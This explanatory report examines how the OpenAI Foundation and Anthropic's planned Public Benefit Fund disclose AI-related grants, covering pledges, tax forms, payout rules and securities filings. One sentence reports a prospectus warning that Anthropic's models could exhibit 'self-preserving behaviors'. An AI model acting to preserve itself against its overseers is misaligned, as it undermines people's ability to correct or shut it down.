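# Public Disclosure of Grantmaking by Nonprofits That Own Frontier AI Companies

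## The nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, and what it has promised to give

The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity that controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. After a restructuring in October 2025, it owned about 26 percent of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at 130 billion dollars. On paper, that made it one of the richest charities in the world. The Foundation has promised 25 billion dollars for health and for what it calls AI resilience, which includes AI safety research and much else. No single public document shows how much of the money goes to AI safety. Outsiders have to piece that together from tax returns, state filings and the Foundation's own announcements, which come out at different times and count different things.

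### From research laboratory to shareholder

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors, whose returns it capped. The nonprofit's own expenses fell from 51 million dollars in 2018 to 3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press story that draws on the tax filings. In 2024 the nonprofit took in 4,433 dollars in contributions and gave away 7.6 million.

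After the board fired and quickly reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, OpenAI began to look at structures that would weaken or end the nonprofit's control. More than 60 organizations formed a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to oppose such a change. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, also looked into the plans, and OpenAI held talks with their offices for nearly a year.

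OpenAI announced the resulting recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The board's chair set out the terms in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received its equity stake. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Microsoft, an early investor, held 27 percent afterwards, worth around 135 billion dollars (Fortune, 2025). Both stakes imply a company worth about 500 billion dollars.

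The charity holds a minority of the company's shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft. It still controls the company because it appoints all of the directors and can replace them at any time, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The attorneys general attached conditions of their own, including a nonprofit veto over new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

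The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive shares in the future. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation gets "significant additional equity" if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The 130 billion figure is already out of date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the shares and share rights together at 167 billion dollars at the end of 2025. In November 2026 a new funding round valued the whole company at 1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. Twenty-six percent of that would be 325 billion, but the company has raised well over 100 billion from investors since the Foundation's stake was set at that percentage, so the stake has probably shrunk. Nearly all of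 this wealth is stock in OpenAI, which filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but does not yet trade on an exchange. To make grants, the Foundation has to turn some of the stock into cash or find cash elsewhere.

### The pledges, in order

In July 2025, before the recapitalization, OpenAI made its first promise, to give 50 million dollars to nonprofits and community organizations through what became the People-First AI Fund. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), 208 organizations shared 40.5 million in December 2025, and the remaining 9.5 million followed in June 2026. The December grants went to groups working on things like AI literacy, civic life and job training, which could spend the money as they saw fit. The Foundation then committed another 50 million for 2026, and on 1 October it named the 163 recipients in *Supporting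 Communities* (2026). Little if any of this money is for AI safety, even broadly defined.

The 25 billion dollar commitment came with the recapitalization. In his October post, Taylor wrote that the Foundation "will initially focus on a $25B commitment across two areas". The first was health and curing diseases, starting with open health datasets and funding for scientists, and the second was "technical solutions to AI resilience", which he compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. He gave no end date, no yearly amount and no division between the two areas, so the Foundation could give 24 billion to health and 1 billion to resilience, or the reverse, and still honour the commitment. When reporters asked about the timeline, OpenAI declined to give more detail, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits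 on Edge* (2026). The closest the Foundation has come to a date since then is a June 2026 footnote, where it wrote that it expects to invest the money "in the years ahead".

The third pledge does have a deadline. On 24 March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that over the next year the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs. The Associated Press reported a pledge "to grant out" a billion dollars, which is stronger than what Taylor wrote. He did not define "invest", which could cover more than grants. By August the Foundation was calling the sum "our goal" in a recruiting notice. Readers have also disagreed about when the year ends. Observer and Inside Philanthropy both took it to mean 2026, but a year counted from the announcement ends in late March 2027.

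These sums overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. Taylor included early spending toward the 25 billion in the 1 billion, and the Foundation also counts the second People-First fund toward the 1 billion.

The 25 billion dollars is about 19 percent of the stake's October 2025 value and more than 3,000 times what the nonprofit gave away in 2024.

### Pledge, approval, payment

Much of the confusion over these numbers comes from mixing up three stages of a grant. An invented example shows the difference.

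Suppose a charity announces in January that it will spend 100 million dollars on independent testing of AI models. This is a pledge, with no recipient yet, and usually nobody could force the charity to follow through. In June its board approves a grant of 6 million to a testing laboratory, to be paid in three yearly instalments, the second and third conditional on progress reports. In September the charity pays the first 2 million. A journalist who asks in December how much the charity has put into AI testing could be told 100 million, 6 million or 2 million, depending on whether the answer counts pledges, approvals or payments. If the laboratory closes the following spring, the charity won't pay the remaining 4 million, but the June announcement of the grant will probably stay on its website unchanged.

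*The Promise of Billions*, a November 2026 editorial in Washington Jewish Week, similarly sorts the giving of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic into wealth promised, committed and distributed.

The distinction between approving grants and paying them already matters for the billion-dollar pledge. On 4 December 2026, a short item on the Chinese business news site TMTPost, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, reported that the Foundation had approved 1 billion dollars in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million. If this is right, the Foundation met its goal almost four months early if approvals count, but was still well short if only payments do. The sourcing is thin, though. The item credits the Foundation's latest tax filing, which covers 2025 and would not ordinarily report grants approved in the autumn of 2026. The figure may well have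 come from the Foundation's spokesperson instead.

### What counts as safety

The word "safety" also causes confusion. In the narrow sense, a safety grant pays for research, evaluation or oversight meant to prevent harm that AI systems themselves cause. Two grants that Observer identified in the nonprofit's 2024 tax data fit this description: $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping AI that is smarter than people under human control. Together they made up about a quarter of the nonprofit's giving that year.

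AI resilience is the Foundation's own category, and it is a lot wider. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the program. In June 2026 Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, named four areas for its initial work:

- defence against engineered pandemics
- cybersecurity for critical systems
- the safety of AI models
- the effect of AI on young people

Only the third comes close to matching the narrow definition. The list is also still changing. Taylor's March version had three areas and did not include cybersecurity. Zaremba wrote that the economic effects of AI also belong to the broader resilience agenda, although the Foundation runs that work as a separate program.

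Whether a project counts can depend on the definition. A laboratory that tests whether a new model deceives its examiners counts as both AI safety and AI resilience. A group that develops indoor air cleaning to stop airborne disease counts as AI resilience, and Zaremba mentions such systems specifically. But it is hard to call that work AI safety, because the harm comes from a pathogen and the equipment would work just as well against ordinary flu. Taylor's March note covers natural outbreaks as well as ones that AI makes possible.

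Work on young people can fall inside or outside the narrow definition. A study of whether chatbots encourage distressed teenagers to hurt themselves is a safety grant because it looks at harm that the system does. A study of how AI tutoring affects learning in schools mostly isn't, even though the money would come from the same part of the program. If each of these four projects received 10 million dollars, the Foundation could report 40 million for AI resilience, while a reader using the narrow definition would count 20 million.

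The real figures have the same problem on a larger scale. Zaremba wrote in June that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but he gave only one total for all four areas. An equal split would put about $33 million into model safety, but he gave no reason to assume one.

The wide category seems reasonable as a view about what is worth funding. Zaremba says the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what people intend, and that the Foundation now sees alignment as one part of the work. If someone uses an AI model to help make a pathogen, early detection and good protective equipment will save lives whichever company built the model.

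But it doesn't settle how to count safety grants. The Foundation controls a company that builds frontier AI systems, and many people who ask about its safety spending want to know whether it pays for independent checks on such systems. A grant that helps a hospital defend against hackers can be excellent without funding those checks. From here on, "safety grant" has the narrow meaning, because that answers their question, and "AI resilience" means the Foundation's wider category.

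### Why outsiders need records, and which ones exist

The OpenAI Foundation exists to benefit the general public. Unlike a company's shareholders, the public cannot elect its directors and has no shares to sell if it dislikes how the Foundation spends money. Members of the public also generally have no standing to sue over that spending. State attorneys general act on their behalf. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, told the Chronicle that a principle from earlier fights over nonprofit health insurers applies here too: charitable assets belong to the public, not to founders and executives.

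The usual internal checks are weak here. As of January 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Altman is chief executive of the company and a director of the Foundation that oversees it. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, asked whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Foundation is also legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that makes most large foundations pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year.

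Taylor responds to this kind of worry by saying that the close tie helps the charity, since its stake grows as the company succeeds and leaves it with more to give. He may turn out to be right, but the critics are mostly asking who decides where the money goes, rather than how much there will be.

The Washington Jewish Week editorial offers a different reply, arguing that people who create wealth and give it away are entitled to choose how it is used, and that the public has no inherent claim to dictate those uses. I don't think this argument applies well here.

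This applies much better to Anthropic's founders, who have pledged 80 percent of their personal holdings, than to the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors are spending assets that already belong to a charity. The editorial itself accepts that the public may ask how much money has actually been given.

Four kinds of record bear on that question:

- **The federal return.** Every year a public charity files Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and the first page of OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 carries the printed notice "Open to Public Inspection".
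- **State filings.** Charities also file with state officials, which for the Foundation means California and Delaware.
- **Reports to the attorneys general.** Under the conditions attached to the recapitalization, the Foundation owes the two attorneys general information that does not automatically reach the public.
- **Voluntary publication.** The Foundation posts announcements and lists of grant recipients on its own website, and it largely chooses what they contain and when they appear.

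Even a complete set of these records would cover only the money, which is just part of what people argue about. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who studies nonprofits, told the Associated Press that tax forms are a poor way to judge OpenAI's charitable work, because an equally important question is whether the product itself serves humanity.

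## How the legal form of the owner decides what must be published

Under American law, what an owner must disclose depends on its legal form, and hardly at all on the size of its holding or its intentions. If a charity that owns 26 percent of an AI company gives a university $2 million for safety research, the grant is listed by name in a tax return that anyone can read. The public may never learn of the same grant if it comes from an AI company's subsidiary.

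Three legal forms matter for the owners of frontier AI companies. Public charities usually get money from many donors, and the larger ones file Form 990 every year. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company, and files Form 990-PF. A limited liability company (LLC) is an ordinary business entity, but a company or a rich individual can also use one to give money away.

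| | Public charity | Private foundation | LLC owned by a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tax return | Form 990 | Form 990-PF | None |
| Grants in the return | Organizations that received more than $5,000 | All grants paid, plus grants approved for future payment | None |
| Minimum yearly payout | None for most | About 5 percent of investment assets | None |
| Limit on owning a business | None for most | Generally 20 percent of voting stock | None |
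| Example | OpenAI Foundation | Gates Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (planned) |

### How the Foundation qualifies as a public charity

Under federal tax law, a charity is a private foundation unless it fits one of a list of exceptions. Charities claim an exception on Schedule A, an attachment to Form 990, which lists twelve options, including church, school and hospital. In its 2024 return, OpenAI claimed the exception for charities that get a substantial part of their support from the government or the general public. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the recapitalization.

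The test covers five years of income. Total support is the sum of the charity's gifts, interest, dividends and similar income. Gifts count as public support, except for any amount a single private donor gave beyond 2 percent of total support. This cap doesn't apply to gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities. The charity passes if public support is at least a third of total support.

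From 2020 to 2024 the nonprofit received $7,693,730 in gifts and $1,175,096 in interest and similar income, for total support of $8,868,826. It reported no gift amounts above the 2 percent cap, so all the gifts counted as public support. They made up 86.75 percent of total support, far above the one-third threshold.

Almost all the money arrived in two years, 2.66 million dollars in 2020 and 5.02 million in 2023, so the nonprofit's public backing may be narrower than it looks. In the other three years combined it took in 9,110 dollars. The 2 percent cap is about 177,000 dollars, so if private donors gave the 2023 money, there must have been at least 29 of them. Another charity may instead have passed on a large gift, to which the cap would not apply.

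The stake in OpenAI does not affect this calculation, because the test is based on gifts and income, not wealth, and the form excludes gains from selling capital assets. The stake was also missing from the balance sheet for the end of 2024, which listed 14.7 million dollars in total assets, nearly all of it cash, and zero on each line for investments, although the nonprofit already controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

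Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. Some commentators had speculated after the recapitalization that it had become a private foundation.

But the one-third test could become harder to pass. Suppose the Foundation sells some shares in 2026, keeps 500 million dollars in the bank and earns 4 percent on it. The gain on the shares is excluded from the calculation, but the 20 million dollars of interest counts toward total support. With no new gifts, public support for 2022 to 2026 would fall to about 19 percent. The Foundation would then need the form's fallback test, which accepts 10 percent if the charity's other circumstances show that it is publicly supported. A large donation from the company would not fix the ratio, because of the 2 percent cap. The 5 million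 dollars from 2023 also drops out of the five-year window with the 2028 return.

This does not mean the Foundation is about to lose its status, and Aprill's reading is the informed one. But even a charity with $167 billion can have a status that depends on a few million dollars in old gifts and bank interest.

### The 167 billion dollars and the payout rule

The 167 billion dollar figure comes from the Foundation's 2025 return, its first since the recapitalization. The New York Times obtained the return and reported on it on 1 December 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces much of the story. The Foundation started 2025 with about 14 million dollars on hand. On 31 December it held about 140.2 billion dollars of equity in the company and rights to shares worth about 26.8 billion. The Times ranked it as the country's largest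 charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente, and noted that it also has more than the two biggest private foundations, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation.

Both parts of the total are estimates, since OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange. The equity figure is the firmer of the two. If 140.2 billion dollars was still 26 percent of the company, the whole company was worth about 540 billion, not far above the 500 billion that OpenAI's October figures implied. The share rights presumably consist mainly of the warrant. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* pointed out that OpenAI did not give the number of shares when it announced the warrant. Valuing the warrant requires guessing OpenAI's share price around 2040, when the warrant's 15 years end.

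A private foundation must distribute a minimum amount each year, mostly as grants. According to the IRS's *Minimum investment return*, the calculation starts with 5 percent of the market value of the foundation's assets, minus any debt it took on to buy them. Assets it uses for its charitable work don't count. The IRS's *Tax on private foundation failure to distribute income* lists some adjustments to this figure, mainly a deduction for taxes on the foundation's income.

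Five percent of $167 billion is $8.35 billion. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025, roughly one two-hundredth of that. At $8.35 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would run out in about three years.

As a public charity, the Foundation owed nothing under the payout rule, so the difference is not a shortfall. Even a private foundation in the same position would have owed much less than 8.35 billion dollars for 2025. Foundations use average asset values over the year, and an asset held for part of the year counts in proportion to the days held. If the stake counts only from 28 October, when OpenAI announced the recapitalization, it was held for 65 days and the payout would be about 1.5 billion dollars.

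The foundation would also have had another year to pay. *Private Foundation*, a guide from the accounting firm Frank Rimerman, gives the example of a foundation that has until 31 December 2027 to complete its payout for 2026. The tax in the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* (2015) applies only after that extra year, at 30 percent of whatever the foundation still has not distributed. The imaginary foundation would therefore have until the end of 2026 to pay out its 1.5 billion, and until the end of 2027 to pay out at least 8.35 billion more. The second amount is larger because the foundation held the stake for all of 2026 and OpenAI's valuation rose during the year.

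The payout rule lets a foundation set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects and carry any excess payout forward for five years, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. For example, a foundation planning to build a large testing institute for AI models might not have to spend the whole sum at once.

The exclusion for charitable assets could matter even more. OpenAI describes the company as having the same mission as the Foundation, so the Foundation could argue that it holds its stake to steer the development of AGI, which is its charitable purpose, and that the stake should stay out of the 5 percent calculation. If that argument succeeded, the required payout would shrink to almost nothing. The argument has an obvious weakness, because Taylor also presents the stake as the source of the Foundation's grant money, which makes it look much like an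 investment. Still, the rule would require 8.35 billion dollars only if the IRS treated the stake as an investment.

### Grants approved for future payment

For someone trying to trace safety grants, the list of grants in Form 990-PF would be more useful than the payout rule. It covers grants the foundation paid during the year and grants it approved for future payment. Intuit's instructions for its tax software show fields for the recipient, the recipient's tax status, the purpose and the amount, and a box marked "Approved for future payment".

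Form 990-PF lists grants paid during the year separately from grants approved for future payment. For the invented grant of 6 million dollars to a testing laboratory, with 2 million paid in the first year, that year's form would show 2 million as paid and 4 million as approved for future payment, next to the laboratory's name. A Form 990-PF for 2026 would likewise let readers check the approval and payment figures in TMTPost.

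Form 990-PF also includes an entry for the market value of all the foundation's assets, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*. If the nonprofit had filed this form for 2024, it would have had to value its interest in OpenAI a year earlier than it did. Another entry marks the first return of a former public charity, so a change in the Foundation's status would be easy to spot.

The form would still not identify safety grants. It has no category for AI safety, and a foundation can fill in the purpose field for each grant with a phrase as vague as "general support".

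### The limit on business holdings

Of the private foundation rules, the ownership limit would change the OpenAI Foundation most. A private foundation can generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, according to Longterm Wiki's *IRS - Excess Business Holdings of Private Foundation*, a summary of the agency's guidance. Shares held by the foundation's insiders, such as its directors and largest donors, count toward the 20 percent. The limit rises to 35 percent if outsiders effectively control the company, and a stake of up to 2 percent is always allowed.

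The Foundation's 26 percent stake exceeds the basic 20 percent limit by 6 points, worth about 32 billion dollars at the end of 2025. It could not easily use the 35 percent limit, because the Foundation itself controls the company. The excess would probably be much larger than 6 points, since the tax regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation appoints all of them.

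In 2018, with the food company Newman's Own in mind, Congress made an exception for a company that a foundation owns outright and whose profits all go to charity. OpenAI would not qualify because it has outside investors. Another exception covers a business closely related to a foundation's charitable purpose. The Foundation would surely claim this one, on the same grounds as it might claim that the stake is a charitable asset. If the claim failed, the Foundation would have to give up all or most of its control of OpenAI.

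### Should the stricter rules apply?

The private-foundation rules are meant for charities that depend on one source of wealth, because these charities have no large group of donors who can stop giving if they hoard money or serve insiders. The OpenAI Foundation fits this description well. It depends on a single company whose chief executive sits on its board, and the gifts that make it a public charity come to less than 0.005 percent of the value of its stake in that company.

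Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a large California grantmaker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. A 5 percent payout rule would directly address that complaint. It would do less to address the criticism from Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity, who called the OpenAI Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program, whether they're spending $50 million or $50 billion". She objects to who controls the money, and a foundation with a board full of company insiders can still meet its payout every year.

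The best argument against private-foundation status is the business-holdings limit, which could force the Foundation to sell or give away its votes and so cause the loss of control that the Eyes on OpenAI coalition formed to prevent. The limit would also rule out the foreign model that observers most often compare with OpenAI. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug companies behind well-known diabetes and weight-loss medicines, which an American private foundation generally could not do. Critics told the Chronicle that the Danish foundation differs from OpenAI's because it has a fully independent board, norms of transparency and large, predictable yearly grants. A foundation can have all of these without a limit on ownership.

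To meet the payout rule by paying 8.35 billion dollars in cash every year, the Foundation would have to sell about 5 percent of its holdings each year, in a company with no public market for its shares. It could instead give shares to other charities, since the IRS counts gifts of property as well as money. The coalition would probably welcome sales anyway, because it wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse.

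Speed is the more serious worry. In June 2026 the Foundation was still looking for an executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy. It awarded $41 million in one year and would have trouble giving away several billion in the next without making many careless grants. AI safety is also a small field that could probably use only a fraction of the money.

On balance, the case for the fuller grant list is much stronger than the case for the ownership limit. The Foundation must already know which grants it has approved, so listing them would take very little work. Current law applies both rules to private foundations, but Congress could require the largest public charities to list their approved grants without limiting their right to control a company. The Foundation could also publish such a list voluntarily.

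### Anthropic's fund and the LLC form

Anthropic has chosen a structure with far fewer public duties. On 18 October 2026 it announced that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. In Reuters, Sultan and Shah describe the planned fund as a wholly owned LLC. The money could go to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, or help for workers affected by AI. Anthropic said the Fund would not use its shares for lobbying or political contributions. AI safety research is not among the examples in the Reuters report, although donations to nonprofits could include it.

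Asianet Newsable's June 2026 article *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion. Five percent of the company would be worth about $48 billion at that valuation, nearly twice the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment.

The Fund could also grow, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent that the company's value rises above a baseline. If the baseline were 965 billion, a rise to about 1.45 trillion would allow the board to bring the Fund to 7 percent, worth around 100 billion. Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline, and news reports differ on what triggers the increase. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, refers to revenue targets, while Sultan and Shah refer to the company's value.

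The Fund would have to publish almost no records. It would not file Form 990 or Form 990-PF, because it would not be a charity. Its LLC form is only part of the reason. An LLC with a single owner is normally treated as part of that owner for federal tax purposes, so disclosure depends on who the owner is. Under the IRS instructions for Schedule I, a charity that makes grants through such an LLC must report them as its own. OpenAI's nonprofit had a wholly owned entity of this kind in 2024, and any grants it made that way would have belonged in its public return. Anthropic is a taxable company, so grants through its LLC would be reflected in a corporate tax return, which the IRS keeps confidential.

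Readers may not be able to identify the Fund's grants from its recipients' disclosures. A university or nonprofit would include money from the Fund in its total contributions, but public charities do not have to publish their donors' names.

The Fund would also face no payout requirement. It could hold its shares for twenty years and give away nothing without breaking any of the rules in this section. This worry may prove unfair, but the safeguards depend on what Anthropic writes into the Fund's governing documents.

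Anthropic has promised to publish more in the coming months about the Fund's governance and structure and the thresholds at which it could grow. It also plans a public-benefit report on progress toward its mission. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report on such progress to its stockholders at least every two years, but generally not to anyone else, so publishing the report would go beyond the legal requirement. Neither promise, as reported, includes a list of grants with names and amounts.

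### What Anthropic's securities filings can show

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus. In the United States, the prospectus is part of Form S-1, a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC lets companies submit drafts confidentially, as long as they file publicly at least 15 days before they start pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and said in its notice of the submission that it had not yet set the price or number of shares (Anthropic, 2026).

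In September, Reuters reported on a warning in the prospectus that Anthropic's models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors". The warning concerns risk, not giving. The June draft came more than four months before the Fund's announcement, so Anthropic would have to describe the Fund in a later version.

Even a complete prospectus would treat Anthropic's three kinds of giving differently.

As a wholly owned subsidiary, the Fund would be included in Anthropic's consolidated accounts. US accounting rules don't count a company's own shares as outstanding when its subsidiary holds them, so the Fund's $48 billion of shares would not appear as an asset on the balance sheet. Investors should still see a description of the Fund, because its 5 percent stake matters to them. If stockholders vote on the Fund after Anthropic lists, the company will also have to file a proxy statement explaining the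 proposal. The Fund's donations could be combined with other costs in a larger expense line.

The founders' promises to give away 80 percent of their holdings are personal. A prospectus has a table of shares held by directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5 percent, and it lists a founder's shares as the founder's own until the founder gives them away. The company may mention the pledges, but they don't change the table.

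**The employee match.** Anthropic has offered to match shares that its employees give to charity. Because the match is the company's own obligation, it is the most likely of the three to produce an audited figure, probably in a note to the accounts. The disclosure would show how many shares Anthropic had given or expected to give, but would not normally name the charities.

Sultan and Shah report that, including the Fund, roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes. The Fund accounts for 5 percentage points. The other 15 presumably come from the founders' pledges and the match, but the report does not break them down. A good prospectus could include that breakdown.

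After a listing, the company would file annual and quarterly reports, and some founders would have to report their own gifts. Directors, executive officers and holders of more than 10 percent must disclose a gift of shares on Form 4, a public filing, within two business days, much faster than on any charity return. The form gives the date and the number of shares, but not necessarily the recipient. Founders outside these groups do not file it.

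Public disclosure depends on where a founder's shares go. If the founder gives them to a private foundation, the foundation's Form 990-PF will eventually list its grants. If the founder uses a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants, the charity will list its grants without linking them to the founder. If the founder puts the shares into a personal LLC, there may be no public record.

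Founders have a strong reason to give shares directly. Aprill explains in *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* that they can deduct the full market value and avoid tax on the gain. A founder who sold 100 million dollars of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe up to 23.8 million in federal tax and have about 76 million left to give. A founder who gave the shares instead could pass on the full 100 million. Members of Congress have objected to the lost revenue, and Aprill places their objections within a wider debate about oversight of tax-exempt organizations.

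### What an OpenAI prospectus would add

OpenAI did not give a timetable or size for the offering when it filed its confidential draft, and there seems to be no public prospectus yet. In November the company was still raising money privately, and in December reporters relied on the Foundation's tax return for the value of its stake. A public filing would appear on EDGAR, the SEC's free online database, under the company's name, OpenAI Group PBC, on the day it became public.

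For now, much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks. The Financial Times reported in June that the company lost about $39 billion in 2025, of which roughly $30 billion was an accounting charge from its old structure, and that the loss excluding non-cash items was $8 billion. In July, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) called for the SEC to get involved.

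A prospectus would probably give the exact number of shares the Foundation owns, its percentage after the latest funding rounds, and the votes attached to those shares. It should also set out the terms of the warrant. If the Foundation planned to sell shares in the offering, the prospectus would list it as a seller and give the amount, along with any period after the listing during which it had agreed not to sell more. These details would be the first good public evidence of how soon the stake could become grant money.

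It would also help explain where the Foundation's cash comes from. The Foundation had about 14 million dollars at the start of 2025 and awarded about 41 million in grants during the year, so it needed at least 27 million more to pay them in full. Companies have to disclose transactions of more than 120,000 dollars with any holder of more than 5 percent of their stock, and a payment from OpenAI to the Foundation would normally qualify. But OpenAI would have no reason to name the Foundation's grantees, because a stockholder's grants are not the company's spending.

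## Reading Form 990 and its lists of grants

Form 990 has twelve core pages and lettered schedules that a charity attaches only if they apply. Someone looking for safety grants can skip most of it. Schedule I, which lists grants to American recipients, matters most, but it is easier to judge after reading the program description and the totals. The examples here come from the return that OpenAI's nonprofit filed for 2024, with its 2023 return for comparison. The layout barely changes from year to year, so the same approach works for later returns.

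Readers can start with Part IV, a checklist of yes-or-no questions that determines which schedules the charity must attach. The 2024 return has no Schedule F, the list of foreign grants, because OpenAI answered "No" to every question that would have required one. Without the checklist, a reader could not tell whether there were no foreign grants that year or the copy was missing pages.

### The program description

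In Part III, a charity describes its three largest programs and gives the cost of each. OpenAI reported a single program for 2024, which cost $7,672,066, including $7,610,333 in grants. One sentence of the description covers that year's grants, mentioning support for "AI alignment research, AI safety research, and economic empowerment initiatives" without naming any recipients.

Most of the rest of Part III is about the company. OpenAI listed milestones it had reached through its control of the for-profit entities, including early work on the video model Sora, free access to the model o1-mini and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also listed safety research, including two papers on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. None of these items has a dollar figure, and the $7.67 million did not pay for them. A reader skimming for the word "safety" could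 easily credit the charity with the company's research.

In its 2023 description, OpenAI described "over $15M" in grants and API credits (free use of its models through software) for nonprofits and researchers. The nonprofit's own grants that year came to $2,641,712. Even if the $15 million included all of them, more than $12 million came from the company, partly as credits, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was cash.

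Odd wording in Part III can also be a harmless clerical error. In its return for 2023, OpenAI called the nonprofit the governing body "for all of OpenAI". In the return for 2024 this became "for all of OpenAI Foundation", which would make the charity its own governing body. Someone seems to have replaced the old name with the new one throughout the document after the recapitalization.

### The grant totals

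Part IX, the statement of expenses, lists grants to US organizations and governments on line 1, to US individuals on line 2, and to all foreign recipients on line 3. In 2024 all $7,610,333 in grants was on line 1 and made up 98 percent of the nonprofit's expenses.

These lines are useful mainly as a check on the schedules. If the grants in the schedules add up to less than the totals in Part IX, the charity has made grants too small to list, or has left something out. OpenAI's add up exactly in both years:

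| Grants to | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US organizations (Schedule I) | $2,209,666 | $7,610,333 |
| US individuals (Schedule I) | $106,000 | $0 |
| Foreign organizations (Schedule F) | $288,000 | $0 |
| Foreign individuals (Schedule F) | $38,046 | $0 |
| Total in Part IX | $2,641,712 | $7,610,333 |

The match means that the nonprofit's lists account for every dollar it recorded as a grant.

### The balance sheet

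Line 18 of the balance sheet (Part X), "Grants payable", is the closest thing on Form 990 to a record of money promised but not yet sent. It gives one total, without naming recipients. OpenAI left it blank for both the start and the end of 2024.

Two other lines on this page will matter more from the 2025 return onwards. Line 12 is for ordinary investments in securities that do not trade publicly, and line 13 is for program-related investments, which a charity makes mainly to advance its mission. The Foundation's equity in the company should appear on this page. If it is on line 13, the Foundation is treating its stake as part of its charitable work. It would need to make that argument if anyone tried to apply the private-foundation rules to it.

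Line 13 is also relevant to the promise to "invest at least $1 billion". If the Foundation buys shares in a company that makes protective equipment, or lends money to a laboratory, the amount would appear on that line and in Schedule D, which gives more detail on the balance sheet. It would not appear in Schedule I, because loans and share purchases are not grants.

### Which year a grant belongs to

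A charity generally fills in Form 990 using the same accounting method as its books. The nonprofit's 2024 return includes unpaid bills and depreciation, so it apparently uses accrual accounting, which records a cost when the charity takes it on, even if it pays later. For grants, the accrual rules depend on whether the promise is conditional.

A charity that makes an unconditional promise records the whole grant in the year of the promise, less a discount for payments due more than a year away, and puts the unpaid part in "Grants payable". A promise is conditional if the recipient has to meet a substantive requirement and the charity can keep the money if the recipient fails to meet it. The charity then records each part of the grant only when the recipient meets the requirement for that part. Routine annual reports do not count as a substantive requirement.

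A hypothetical $6 million grant to a testing laboratory, payable in three yearly instalments of $2 million, could appear in two ways. If the laboratory only has to file routine progress reports, the charity records about $6 million in the first year and nothing in the next two. If each later instalment depends on the laboratory finishing an agreed set of tests, the charity records $2 million a year. The press release would give $6 million in both cases, and Schedule I has no column showing which treatment the charity used.

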